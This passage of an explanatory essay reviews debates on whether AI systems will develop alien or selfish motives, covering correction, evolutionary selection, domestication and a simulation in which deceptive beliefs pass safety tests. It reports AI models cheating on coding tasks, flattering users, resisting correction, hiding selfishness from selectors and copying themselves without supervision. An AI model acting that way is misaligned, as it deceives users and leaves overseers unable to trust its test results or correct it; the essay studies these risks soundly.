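Yudkowsky and Soares list other cases in their online supplement, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien motives. This is good evidence against the claim that AI motives must be alien, but a human vice can also be dangerous in a powerful system. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and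 GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. This is evidence that correction works while people can still carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares think correction will fail once an AI is strong enough to resist it, and no experiment on a weaker system can fully settle whether they are right.

### Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a different evolutionary argument, based on competition among many AI systems rather than on how training shapes any one of them. AI systems vary, developers copy some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals, so the conditions for natural selection hold. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and organisms help each other mainly when they are related or can expect something in return. Hendrycks thought these exceptions were unlikely to protect humans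 from much more capable AIs. He therefore expected selection to favour the AIs that were best at preserving themselves and gaining power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on domestication, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks by pointing out that dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people seldom gets to breed. They accuse him of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

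They treat a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are still domesticated, because companies decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Unlike ordinary evolution, AI development also mixes lines of descent, because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems. Engineers can also redesign a system in one large step because they partly understand how it works.

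Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that were best at killing. Competition between companies might also have results that none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies, such as aviation, and conclude that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish products, since customers help decide which products succeed. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dangerous AI systems if these "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

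Breeders can select only for traits they can detect, so an AI that understood how people were selecting might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

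Harmful traits could, however, build up without any AI intending to hide them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of models that each held a set of "beliefs". Every belief had an effect on a safety test and a true value to the world, and models that did better on the test produced more copies. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it helped on the test but did harm in the world. In the simplest version, the share of such beliefs at the start is

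1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between a belief's test result and its true value, and the angle is in radians. Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% if the two are unrelated, about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if they match perfectly. When the test was unrelated to true value, selection raised that share to about 35% in the final population.

In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three groups, one of them mostly deceptive. Even when that group supplied a tenth of the beliefs, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, though some of these could have come from the other two groups. Deception fell significantly without a drop in test results only when the models could mutate and the tests both changed over time and became better at detecting true value.

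The simulation contains no real AI systems and assumes that selection depends only on test results. Real developers also learn from how their systems behave after release. They could estimate ρ for their own tests by comparing test results with that behavior, although the comparison would leave out harm that takes years to appear.
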